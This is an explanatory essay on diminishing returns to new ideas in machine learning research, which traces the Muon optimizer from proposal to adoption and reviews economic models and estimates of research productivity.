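# Diminishing Returns to New Ideas in Machine Learning Research: Limits on Reading and the Cost of Testing

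## The steps from a new idea to a better model

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to examples, instead of following rules that a person wrote. Much of the research consists of ideas for improving this process. An idea here is a specific change to how people build or train a model, such as a new kind of layer or a new rule for updating the model's numbers. The field has far more researchers and papers than it had twenty years ago, but the number of useful ideas has not grown as fast. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of effort brings less than the one before.

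An idea passes through five steps before it improves a model that people use: someone proposes it, other people learn of it, someone tries it in a small experiment, someone with a larger budget tries it near the size of a real product, and a developer adopts it. Muon, a method for training neural networks, went through all five between 2024 and 2026, and the people involved published enough for an outsider to follow each step.

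### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next.

Training sets a model's parameters. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) describes how this works for language models. The computer goes through a large body of text and, at each word, shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct next word more probable. The loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it is lower when the model gave more probability to the words that actually came next. At each step the computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower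 the loss, and the list of these slopes is the gradient.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. For years most developers of large language models used AdamW, which works out the size of the change separately for each parameter. Developers also have to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, by hand before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how large the changes are.

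Researchers count the arithmetic in these steps in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Compute is the processing work, or the hardware, that goes into training, running or testing models. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOPs needed for training by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, then by six. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Twenty tokens per parameter is roughly what researchers consider the best use of a fixed training budget.

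Loss falls predictably as compute grows, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. One that researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI fitted for AdamW reads

$$L = 2.608 \times C^{-0.054}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the compute. The small exponent means slow progress. By simple arithmetic, each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than 4 percent, and halving the loss would take some 375,000 times as much compute, if the formula held that far. But the regularity is valuable. Researchers can train a few small models, draw the curve and estimate what a larger one would achieve. They can also draw a second curve for a model with some new idea in it and see whether it lies lower.

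Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, measures the effect of better algorithms as the increase in compute that would have improved performance by the same amount. The estimated pace of progress can vary by around a factor of ten depending on the performance level the analyst picks, because an old method may need an enormous amount of compute to match a modern result but only a little to match an easy one.

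### Proposal and notice

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and Keller Jordan and six co-authors described it in 2024. Where AdamW handles each parameter alone, Muon handles a whole matrix of parameters at once. One step of it looks like this:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + \nabla L(W_{t-1})$$
$$O_t = \text{NewtonSchulz}(M_t)$$
$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, O_t$$

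The first line keeps a running total of gradients, $M$, in which older gradients count for less and less. The last line changes the parameters $W$ by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets. The middle line is new. A typical update matrix is large in a few directions and close to zero in the others. Newton–Schulz makes these sizes nearly equal through a short series of matrix multiplications, usually five rounds. This is called orthogonalizing the matrix. The hope is that the network then also learns from the directions in which the update was small.

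On the public code page, *Muon optimizer*, Jordan claims over 30 percent better sample efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from the same text, for less than 3 percent extra running time. He also made Muon easy to adopt. Anyone can install the code with one command, and someone who already has good AdamW settings should need to tune only Muon's learning rate. The contest also publicized Muon, since a new record gives other entrants a direct reason to look at how it was achieved.

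### The small experiment

The evidence on Jordan's page comes from a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Experiments of this size take so little compute that researchers can repeat them many times. Researchers first test nearly every idea at this scale, but the results can be badly misleading.

Much of the trouble comes from the baseline, the existing method that a new one is compared with. A researcher who tunes a new optimizer carefully but runs AdamW on borrowed settings will find a gain even if the new optimizer is no better. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made training up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model. Many papers had claimed the same twofold speedup for their new optimizers.

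The team then compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW on equal terms. They tuned each one by changing one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeating until nothing helped. No optimizer beat the tuned AdamW by more than 1.4 times. Muon was among the best, but its lead shrank from about 1.3 times for the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters with eight times the usual amount of text. The team also found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in a run, so a test that stops early may pick the worse one.

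### The test near full scale

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Moonshot AI used Muon to train larger models, its gain over AdamW shrank as the models and the amount of text grew. Some parameters kept growing during training until they passed the range that the number format stores precisely. To fix this, the team added weight decay, a technique already used in AdamW that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step.

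To check that weight decay was what mattered, they ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in three ways: with AdamW, with Muon, and with Muon plus weight decay. Plain Muon learned fastest at the start, but Muon with weight decay finished with the lowest loss. A shorter experiment would have missed this because the problem with plain Muon took time to appear.

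Another problem was that the average size of a Muon update shrinks as the longer side of the matrix grows, so large matrices change too little and very small ones change enough to make training unstable. Liu and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by the square root of the longer side. They then multiplied it by 0.2, which brings Muon's changes to about the size of AdamW's. With both adjustments, Muon could reuse the hyperparameters already tuned for AdamW.

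The team then searched for good AdamW settings and measured scaling laws by training models of five sizes, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's FLOPs to reach the same loss. Its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an idea cuts the compute needed for a given performance, was therefore about 1.9.

Liu and colleagues found that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute, a much larger gain than the factor of 1.1 that Wen and colleagues measured. Both teams tuned AdamW, so a weak baseline is an unlikely explanation. However, they trained on different amounts of text. Liu and colleagues used the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, while the 1.1 comes from eight times that ratio. Liu and colleagues' fitted curves also hint that Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows. The exponents are −0.052 for Muon and −0.054 for AdamW, which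 implies that the 52 percent would rise to about 57 percent with ten times the compute. The gain from an idea may well vary with scale, but a difference of 0.002 between two rounded numbers is weak evidence for a forecast.

In the last part of the test, Moonshot used Muon to train a real model, Moonlight, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has about 16 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a little over 2 billion of them for any one token. For comparison, the team also trained the same model with AdamW and tested both versions after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version solved 37.2 percent of the problems in a coding test, and the AdamW version solved 29.3 percent. The two scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge, and the AdamW version did better on one reasoning test. Both models were only partway through the training schedule at that point,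 and Wen and colleagues later warned about this kind of comparison.

### Adoption

In September 2025, Wen and colleagues still described Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the notable exception among large models, nearly all of which used AdamW. Other developers have since adopted Muon. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek lists Muon among the key upgrades for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and credits it with faster and more stable training. NVIDIA, which makes the chips on which most developers train, now supports Muon in its training software and names GLM-5 as another model that used it. PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks, includes Muon as a built-in option and lets users choose between Jordan's original scaling of the updates and Moonshot's.

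Adoption still takes work. *Motif 3* (2026) describes how the language model's developers had to spread the matrix calculations over many chips without repeating any, and how they moved Muon's running totals out of the chips' memory between steps. They also had to restrain certain values inside the model that grow under Muon, and one version of the restraint kept shrinking a set of parameters until they were close to zero. In the tests in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), which went up to about 5 × 10²² FLOPs, Muon matched or beat AdamW on both large models, but in one of them, one type of layer trained better with AdamW.

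DeepSeek introduced Muon together with a new attention mechanism and new connections between layers, so the finished model's quality does not show how much Muon contributed. A full-size ablation would show this, but it would take about as much compute as the original run. The table shows how quickly the compute required rises. Liu and colleagues and DeepSeek published the parameter and token counts, and the FLOPs are rough estimates from the six-FLOP rule.

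| Training run | Parameters at work on each token | Tokens of text | Approximate FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in Moonshot's scaling law | 399 million | 8.9 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Largest model in Moonshot's scaling law | 1.5 billion | 39 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Moonlight | 2.2 billion | 5.7 trillion | 8 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek's run took over 100 times the compute of Moonlight, and over 400,000 times that of the smallest model in the table.

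### Where an idea can stop

Muon got through. Most proposals do not, and they can fail at any of the five steps.

There may be too few good proposals to begin with. Researchers published many optimizers with claims of a twofold speedup, but under equal tuning the gains were much smaller and similar to one another. If a shortage of good proposals is holding the field back, hiring more researchers should help, and it is unclear why more researchers do not produce proportionally more ideas.

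A good proposal may also go unread. Other researchers had used Muon's central step, orthogonalizing the updates, in 2015 and 2016, though with a slower numerical method and without the running total of gradients. Muon's developers added a note about that work to their description only in July 2025, which suggests that they had not come across it earlier. Nobody can read everything the field publishes, and it matters how much this limit keeps people from using existing ideas.

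Finally, a proposal may go untested because nobody who believes in it can pay for the test. Without the money for larger and longer runs, Moonshot would not have found the fault that weight decay fixed. Douglas and Verstyuk treat researchers and compute as two inputs that jointly produce progress, much as economists treat a factory's workers and machines. On that view, a field with many people and little compute would accumulate proposals that it cannot test. Computing has become far cheaper over the decades, which raises the questions of what changes when tests become cheap and whether some of the untested proposals were good all along.

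## Why twice as many researchers do not find twice as many ideas

A field that hires more researchers usually progresses faster, but not in proportion to the hiring. Computer chips are the best-known case. For about half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate held steady, research productivity, which they define as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people working on it, fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

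The result depends on Bloom and colleagues counting an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage, so that a change that cuts the cost of training by 10 percent counts the same for a tiny model and a huge one. They concede that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", where exponential growth means growth by a steady percentage. Many economic models had assumed that a constant number of researchers could sustain such growth indefinitely, but in chips and many other cases they could not.

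### The idea production function

Economists describe the relationship with an idea production function, a formula that links the rate of progress to the number of researchers and the progress already made. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply it to software in *Estimating Idea Production*. It reads

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

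where $A$ is efficiency, which doubles when a model reaches the same performance with half the compute. The left side is the growth rate of $A$. On the right, $S$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the general pace.

The exponent $\lambda$ measures the duplication effect, the loss when people working at the same time find the same things. If $\lambda$ is 1, there is no loss, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate by only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, and a laboratory needs four times the staff to double its rate of progress.

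The exponent $\beta$ measures the harder-to-find effect, the fall in research productivity as researchers use up the easier ideas. If $\beta$ is above zero, the percentage rate of progress of a constant-size team slows as the team advances.

Suppose now that $A$ grows at a steady rate. The right side of the formula must then stay constant, so $S^{\lambda}$ has to rise exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. A quantity raised to a power grows at that power times its own growth rate. Writing $g_A$ and $g_S$ for the growth rates of efficiency and staff, this gives

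$$\lambda\, g_S = \beta\, g_A \quad\text{and so}\quad g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_S = r\, g_S$$

The ratio $r$ is the returns to research effort. If $r$ is 0.825 and the number of researchers grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency grows by 8.25 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, efficiency grows more slowly each year. If a field had employed 1 percent more researchers in every year of its history, its efficiency today would be about $r$ percent higher.

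The ratio of 0.825 is Erdil and colleagues' estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have made it steadily more efficient. Their fitted values were 0.392 for $\lambda$ and 0.476 for $\beta$, but other pairs of values give the same ratio. The table shows what the formula implies for two such pairs.

| | $\lambda$ = 1, $\beta$ = 1.21 | $\lambda$ = 0.392, $\beta$ = 0.476 |
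|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after staff doubles, efficiency unchanged | 2.0 times the old rate | 1.3 times the old rate |
| Growth rate after efficiency doubles, staff unchanged | 43% of the old rate | 72% of the old rate |
| Time the same staff need for the next doubling of efficiency | 2.3 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| Staff needed to keep the old growth rate after efficiency doubles | 2.3 times as many | 2.3 times as many |

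In the long run, staff must grow 2.3-fold for every doubling of efficiency, both with $\lambda$ at 1 and with the fitted values, but the two cases differ a great deal in the short run. With $\lambda$ at 1, a laboratory that doubles its team immediately doubles its pace, but a team of fixed size then slows down quickly. With the fitted values, new staff add little, but a team of fixed size slows down less.

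The two exponents are hard to measure separately because, when staff and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the data determine only their ratio. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with data for the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014. Research staff and productivity moved together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 years of data carried about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would. They could not even rule out that $\lambda$ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in research staff drove American productivity must have other reasons. The reasons people usually give concern what happens inside a growing field.

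### What happens as a field grows

One reason is that separate teams can find the same idea at about the same time. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, released a way of training the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new examples such as images. A month later three researchers at DeepMind released essentially the same method, and Kingma and Welling later acknowledged that the other team had worked independently. Either team alone would have given the field the idea.

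Such overlaps grow with the number of researchers. If 100 equally good ideas are within reach and each researcher picks one at random, 50 researchers will find about 39 different ideas on average, because some pick the same one. Doubling to 100 researchers raises this to about 63, which is 1.6 times as many, and doubling again to 200 raises it to about 87, only 1.4 times as many again. So $\lambda$ need not be fixed. It falls as a field gets crowded, unless new ideas come within reach as fast as new researchers arrive.

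Researchers do not choose projects at random, and this can make matters worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model how scientists decide which project to take on and how long to work on it when someone else might publish first. In the model, the most promising projects attract the most people and are also the most rushed, so the work on them is the lowest in quality. Hill and Stein test this in structural biology, where the incentives resemble those in machine learning but the work is quite different. The many similar replacements for AdamW that Wen and colleagues compared are consistent with researchers crowding onto one problem.

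Some of this duplicated effort is useful, because a second team that finds the same thing also confirms it, and in machine learning a badly tuned baseline can create an apparent gain. Even so, Erdil and colleagues cite a survey of published estimates, most of them for whole economies or industries, that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time.

The harder-to-find effect would remain even if nobody duplicated anyone's work. People tend to try obvious, easy ideas first, and each improvement a developer adopts raises the bar for the next one. Economists call this "fishing out". Earlier discoveries also help later ones by supplying tools and starting points, which economists call "standing on shoulders". $\beta$ measures only the net effect of the two. If $\beta$ is exactly 1, each researcher adds the same absolute amount to efficiency as before, but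 this amount is a shrinking percentage of the total. The fitted value for Stockfish is 0.476, which implies that the absolute gains grew as the program improved, but not fast enough to keep the percentage steady. Ideas can therefore get harder to find in this sense even while a field's discoveries are worth more every year.

A growing field may also have to hire people who are less suited to research. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that this explains a substantial part of the measured fall in American research productivity. They model how workers choose between research and other jobs, use earnings data to estimate who chooses each, and find that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as the research sector expanded. If so, part of the decline is temporary, because it comes from a rise in the share of the workforce doing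 research, which cannot continue forever.

It is uncertain whether this holds in machine learning. The field has grown quickly, which would strengthen the effect, but high pay may have drawn very able people from other fields. The effect is also easy to confuse with duplication. If doubling the staff lowers average ability by 20 percent, the larger team can do 1.6 times as much, which is almost exactly the result of the calculation with 100 researchers and 100 ideas. A headcount and a record of progress are therefore not enough to tell the two effects apart.

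Finally, more researchers may have to share the same computers. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips for experiments and a useful test occupies 100 of them for a week. The laboratory can run ten tests a week whether it has 20 researchers or 40. The extra researchers can help choose better tests and study the results more closely, but they cannot try twice as many ideas. Erdil and colleagues warn that an estimate based only on the number of researchers leaves out growth in experiment compute, the compute researchers spend on trying ideas. If both grow together, some of the progress attributed to researchers in such an estimate came from the hardware.

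For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting tests instead of people. They used the number of tests that developers completed each day on Fishtest, a platform that spreads test games over many computers. With $\lambda$ at 0.392, doubling the number of tests raised the rate of progress by only about a third. More testing would therefore not have restored proportional returns, at least in chess. The evidence that tests mattered is statistically significant but fairly weak. Developers may also run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case progress would partly explain the amount of testing.

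### Research as a search for the best draw

The idea production function describes a slowdown but does not explain it. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) suggests why productivity growth and the number of patents in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold.

In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, a 1994 working paper, each idea is a random draw from a fixed distribution of quality. A draw is useful only if it beats the best so far. Nobody forgets a good technique, so the best can only improve, and beating it takes more and more draws. Optimizers fit this model well. A developer normally trains a set of parameters with one optimizer, so a new one that is worse than the current choice adds nothing, however much work went into it.

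*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that after $K$ draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about $1/K$, whatever the distribution. That chance is about 1 percent after 100 draws and 0.1 percent after 1,000. Researchers who go from 100 draws to 200 can expect only about 0.7 new records from the second hundred, which is the sum of the chances for each draw.

The value of a record depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that describes rare and very good ideas. The next table gives the average value of the best draw out of 100 and out of 200 for four standard distributions.

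| Distribution of idea quality | Average best of 100 | Average best of 200 | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1, so there is a hard ceiling | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| Bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.51 | 2.75 | 10% |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 5.19 | 5.88 | 13% |
| Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 41% |

An exponential distribution has a thin tail, in which the chance of a draw above a given level shrinks by a fixed factor with each equal step upward. If its mean is 1, a draw that beats the record beats it by 1 on average, so the percentage gain shrinks as the record rises. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, in which extremely good draws are rare but much more common than under an exponential. If its exponent is 2, a draw that beats the record is on average twice as large as the record, whether the record is 10 or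 10,000. New records become rarer at the same rate in both cases, but the average percentage gain stays constant in the Pareto case.

Jones's theorem makes this exact. As $K$ grows, the best draw $Z$ climbs just fast enough that $K$ times the probability of beating it stays roughly stable, apart from random variation. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability of beating $Z$ is $e^{-Z}$. For a Pareto distribution with exponent $a$ and minimum 1, it is $Z^{-a}$. Holding $K$ times each of these steady gives

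$$Z \approx \ln K \ \text{(exponential)} \qquad\qquad Z \propto K^{1/a} \ \text{(Pareto)}$$

With $a = 2$, doubling the draws multiplies the best by $2^{1/2}$, or 1.41, which is the gain in the table.

In the Pareto case, if each researcher makes one draw per period and efficiency $A$ is the quality of the best draw, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $S \times A^{-a}$. This is the earlier idea production function with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = a$, so $r = 1/a$. A thinner tail means a larger $a$ and faster diminishing returns. With an exponential distribution, $r$ is not constant. It is about 0.2 after 100 draws and about 0.07 after a million, and it keeps falling.

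The shape of the tail also depends on the scale used to measure the draws. If the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a Pareto tail. Two people may therefore disagree about the tail while describing the same search, if one thinks of ideas as adding points to a test score and the other thinks of them as multiplying efficiency.

Nobody knows whether gains in machine learning have a thin or a heavy tail. The modest gains of those optimizers look like draws from a thin tail, though ten optimizers are far too few to settle the question. Stockfish's efficiency, by contrast, jumped in 2020, when its developers began to judge chess positions with a small neural network. To fit the data, Erdil and colleagues had to use a distribution that allows such jumps. If a field's gains come mostly from rare jumps like this, more attempts remain worthwhile for longer, but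 a few years without one are weak evidence that the ideas have run out.

### Combining old ideas

Kortum needed a Pareto tail to explain steady growth, and Jones finds this uncomfortable because there is no obvious reason why ideas should follow that distribution. To keep his model simple, Kortum also left out any help that one discovery gives to another, but he suggested that future work could let research successes shift the distribution upward.

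The strongest objection to the pessimistic view is that new ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients, there are $2^N$ possible recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. The economist Paul Romer pointed out in 1993 that a children's chemistry set allows more distinct combinations than there are atoms in the universe. On this argument, every new idea in machine learning doubles the number of things to try, so there seems to be little reason to worry about running out.

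Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a theory of growth on this process, which he compared to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get new ones. He concluded that growth is limited mainly by people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones, rather than by their ability to generate them. Most combinations are also bad. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, who asked whether most of them were "like chicken ice cream".

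Jones combines the two lines of thought by keeping Kortum's rule that only the best draw counts and treating each draw as a recipe, so that $N$ ingredients give $K = 2^N$ draws. With an exponential tail, the value of the best recipe rises with the logarithm of $K$, which is proportional to $N$. The rapid growth in the number of recipes thus offsets the thinness of the tail. By the same arithmetic as in the table, doubling the ingredients from ten to twenty nearly doubles the average best, from 7.5 among 1,024 recipes to 14.4 among about a million.

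Combinations also produce steady growth from the bell curve, which has a thinner tail than the exponential, but at half the rate. The tail of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, is too thin for combinations to sustain steady growth. With a tail as heavy as the lognormal's, where the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, growth speeds up without limit.

There is some evidence that combinations matter. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to over 75 percent in recent decades. He also proposes a way to test his model against Kortum's. If ideas come from a heavy-tailed distribution, each valuable idea is large, and a constant number per year is enough for steady growth. If the tail is thin, each valuable idea is small, and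 the number must keep rising. Kortum saw a flat trend in patents that Americans filed at home. Jones points to later evidence that patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours his model. Machine learning also has far more papers than before, but this is weak support, because more duplicated or minor work would also raise the count.

Even if Jones is right, the number of researchers still has to grow. In his model, researchers add ingredients one after another and learn how good all the resulting recipes are. The number of ingredients they have dealt with, $N$, follows a formula of the same kind as the idea production function. Its long-run growth rate is

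$$g_N = \frac{\lambda\, g_L}{1-\varphi}$$

where $g_L$ is the growth rate of the population, and with it of the number of researchers. The number $\varphi$ is below 1 and measures how much past work helps or hinders new work. If $g_L$ is zero, so is $g_N$, and growth fades away. Combinations explain how a growing research workforce can keep up steady progress with a thin tail. They do not allow a constant one to do so.

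The model also assumes that testing is easier than it is. To go from ten ingredients to twenty, researchers have to learn the quality of about a million new recipes, which in machine learning usually means training a model for each one. The smallest run in Moonshot's scaling-law experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At that size, trying every combination of ten ideas would take about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, roughly a quarter of the compute Moonshot used to train Moonlight. Trying every combination of twenty would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the results would apply only to a model far too small to be useful.

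If ideas worked independently, researchers could avoid most of these tests. They would test each idea once, keep the ones that help and add up the gains. But twenty ideas would then give no more than that sum. A combination offers something extra only when its ideas interact, as Muon did with weight decay, and researchers have to run the experiment to find out whether they do. In practice they test a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and choose them by judgment, so the argument from abundance depends on how well they can guess which ones are worth the compute.

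## Measurements of research productivity in machine learning

Theory does not determine how quickly returns diminish in a particular field, so researchers have to measure it. They need a record of effort, a record of progress and a rule for comparing the two. Bloom and colleagues set the pattern for such measurements. They measured effort by dividing research spending by a researcher's typical wage, which gives the number of researchers the budget could have hired. For computer chips, that number rose 18-fold while transistor density grew at a steady 35 percent a year, so research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year.

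The economist Matt Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the work of Bloom and colleagues and similar studies. According to the review, research productivity tends to fall in most places, with exceptions. Cotton and wheat breeders kept yields growing steadily for long periods without adding researchers. In information services, the sector closest to software, the results are mixed, and in Germany productivity growth per researcher was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before. Bloom and colleagues did not study machine learning.

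### Authors and benchmark scores

Tamay Besiroglu measured research productivity in machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. To measure effort, he counted the people who had published papers on a topic, using a catalogue of journal articles and an online archive of papers. To measure progress, he used benchmarks, which are fixed tests that many research groups run to compare results, such as sorting a standard set of images into categories. He had 56 such measures for computer vision alone. According to Clancy, the number of computer vision authors rose about tenfold, but scores did not improve any faster. If the pace had stayed exactly the same, improvement per author would have fallen to about a tenth of its earlier level. The pattern was similar in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

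The size of the measured fall in research productivity depends on how the analyst converts scores into a growth rate. Suppose the best model's accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent and later from 95 to 97.5 percent. The later gain is half as large in percentage points, but both gains halve the number of errors, so progress measured by errors has not slowed. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so a measure based on points must eventually show a slowdown, whatever happens to the supply of ideas.

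Many authors may also be working on something other than the benchmark. Clancy discusses this objection for Bloom and colleagues' cases. Plant breeders, for example, also work on resistance to pests and drought, which adds little to yields in a good year. He replies that the shift toward such work would have to be implausibly large. Research on corn grew between 6-fold and 20-fold, so the share of it aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent for productivity to have stayed constant. For Besiroglu's result, the share aimed at the benchmark would have had to fall by about 90 percent. That is still a large fall, but it is more plausible in machine learning, since someone who uses an existing model to read medical scans may count as a computer vision author without ever trying to raise a benchmark score. The true fall in productivity is probably smaller than the count of authors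 suggests.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

In a later study with Ege Erdil and Anson Ho, Besiroglu measured progress as efficiency, which has no ceiling. They estimated $r$, the returns to research effort, for two areas of machine learning and two older kinds of software, in addition to the 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish. One of the machine learning areas was reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Its sample efficiency is higher when the program needs fewer attempts. The older kinds of software were SAT solvers, which decide whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming solvers, which find the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks.

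| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of $r$ | 90% interval for $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (sample efficiency) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

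In the long run, efficiency grows faster than research effort if $r$ is above 1 and more slowly if $r$ is below 1. An $r$ above 1 is consistent with the finding that research productivity is falling. If $r$ is 1.44 and the number of researchers grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency grows by 14.4 percent a year. Sustaining that rate takes 10 percent more researchers each year, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls by about 9 percent a year.

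The value 1 becomes important when progress itself adds to research effort. Suppose each gain in efficiency raised effort in the same proportion, as could happen if the software did the research. The number of researchers $S$ in the idea production function would then rise in step with $A$, and the formula would become

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha\, A^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = \alpha\, A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

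When $r$ is above 1, $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. Each doubling of efficiency would make growth about a third faster with the median values for computer vision (1.41 for $\lambda$ and 0.985 for $\beta$), and about 6 percent slower with the values for Stockfish. The threshold for $r$ can differ in other models. If research effort comes from an economy's accumulated capital, for example, growth can accelerate even when $r$ is below 1, because reinvestment adds to the feedback.

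Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and the figure behind it is among the roughest. Erdil and colleagues combined a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The data for Stockfish are much better, but with a standard error of 0.15, they could not rule out an $r$ of 1 there either.

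### Why the intervals are so wide

The idea production function has three unknown parameters, $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Estimating them requires data on efficiency growth over at least three periods, and more if the data are noisy. For each field in the table, Erdil and colleagues had only the average growth rate over the whole period. They therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. They chose a deliberately vague starting range for $r$, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from about 0.03 to 37.5. The single observation for computer vision narrowed the interval for $r$ to between 0.82 and 2.42, but the separate exponents remained very uncertain, with an interval for $\lambda$ from 0.29 to 6.02.

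With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues chose assumptions under which effort and efficiency typically both grow steadily, and they warn that this choice affected the results. The median estimates are close to the simple ratio of the growth rate of efficiency to that of effort, which is 1.45 for computer vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning.

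That simple division can be badly wrong when the two quantities have not settled into steady growth. Stockfish's efficiency and number of tests had not. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, so division gives an $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full record. If the lower estimate is right, a 23 percent annual rise in testing can sustain only about 19 percent annual growth in efficiency, so Stockfish's early pace could not have lasted. Machine learning may be in a similar position, since efficiency in computer vision was doubling every nine months while the field was young. A single ten-year average cannot show whether that pace was already slowing.

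The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because they assume that the formula is right and that the analyst counted the right people. Neither assumption is easy to check.

### Whom to count

For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted authors whose papers a public database had tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers). Their figures imply that the number of such authors doubled about every 13 months, a rise of nearly 600-fold in ten years. Besiroglu's count for computer vision rose about tenfold. The two counts cover different groups and periods, but the gap shows how much measured growth depends on who is counted. Few people worked on deep learning in 2012, so a narrow count starts low and grows very fast. A broader count would grow more slowly, and the same gains in efficiency would then give a higher $r$.

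A narrow count of researchers leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose tools and ideas contributed to the progress, while a broad count includes many who had nothing to do with it, so it is hard to say which is better. Counting authors also gives a student with one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher, and it misses people at companies who do not publish. The last problem has probably grown as more of the work has moved to companies that keep their methods secret.

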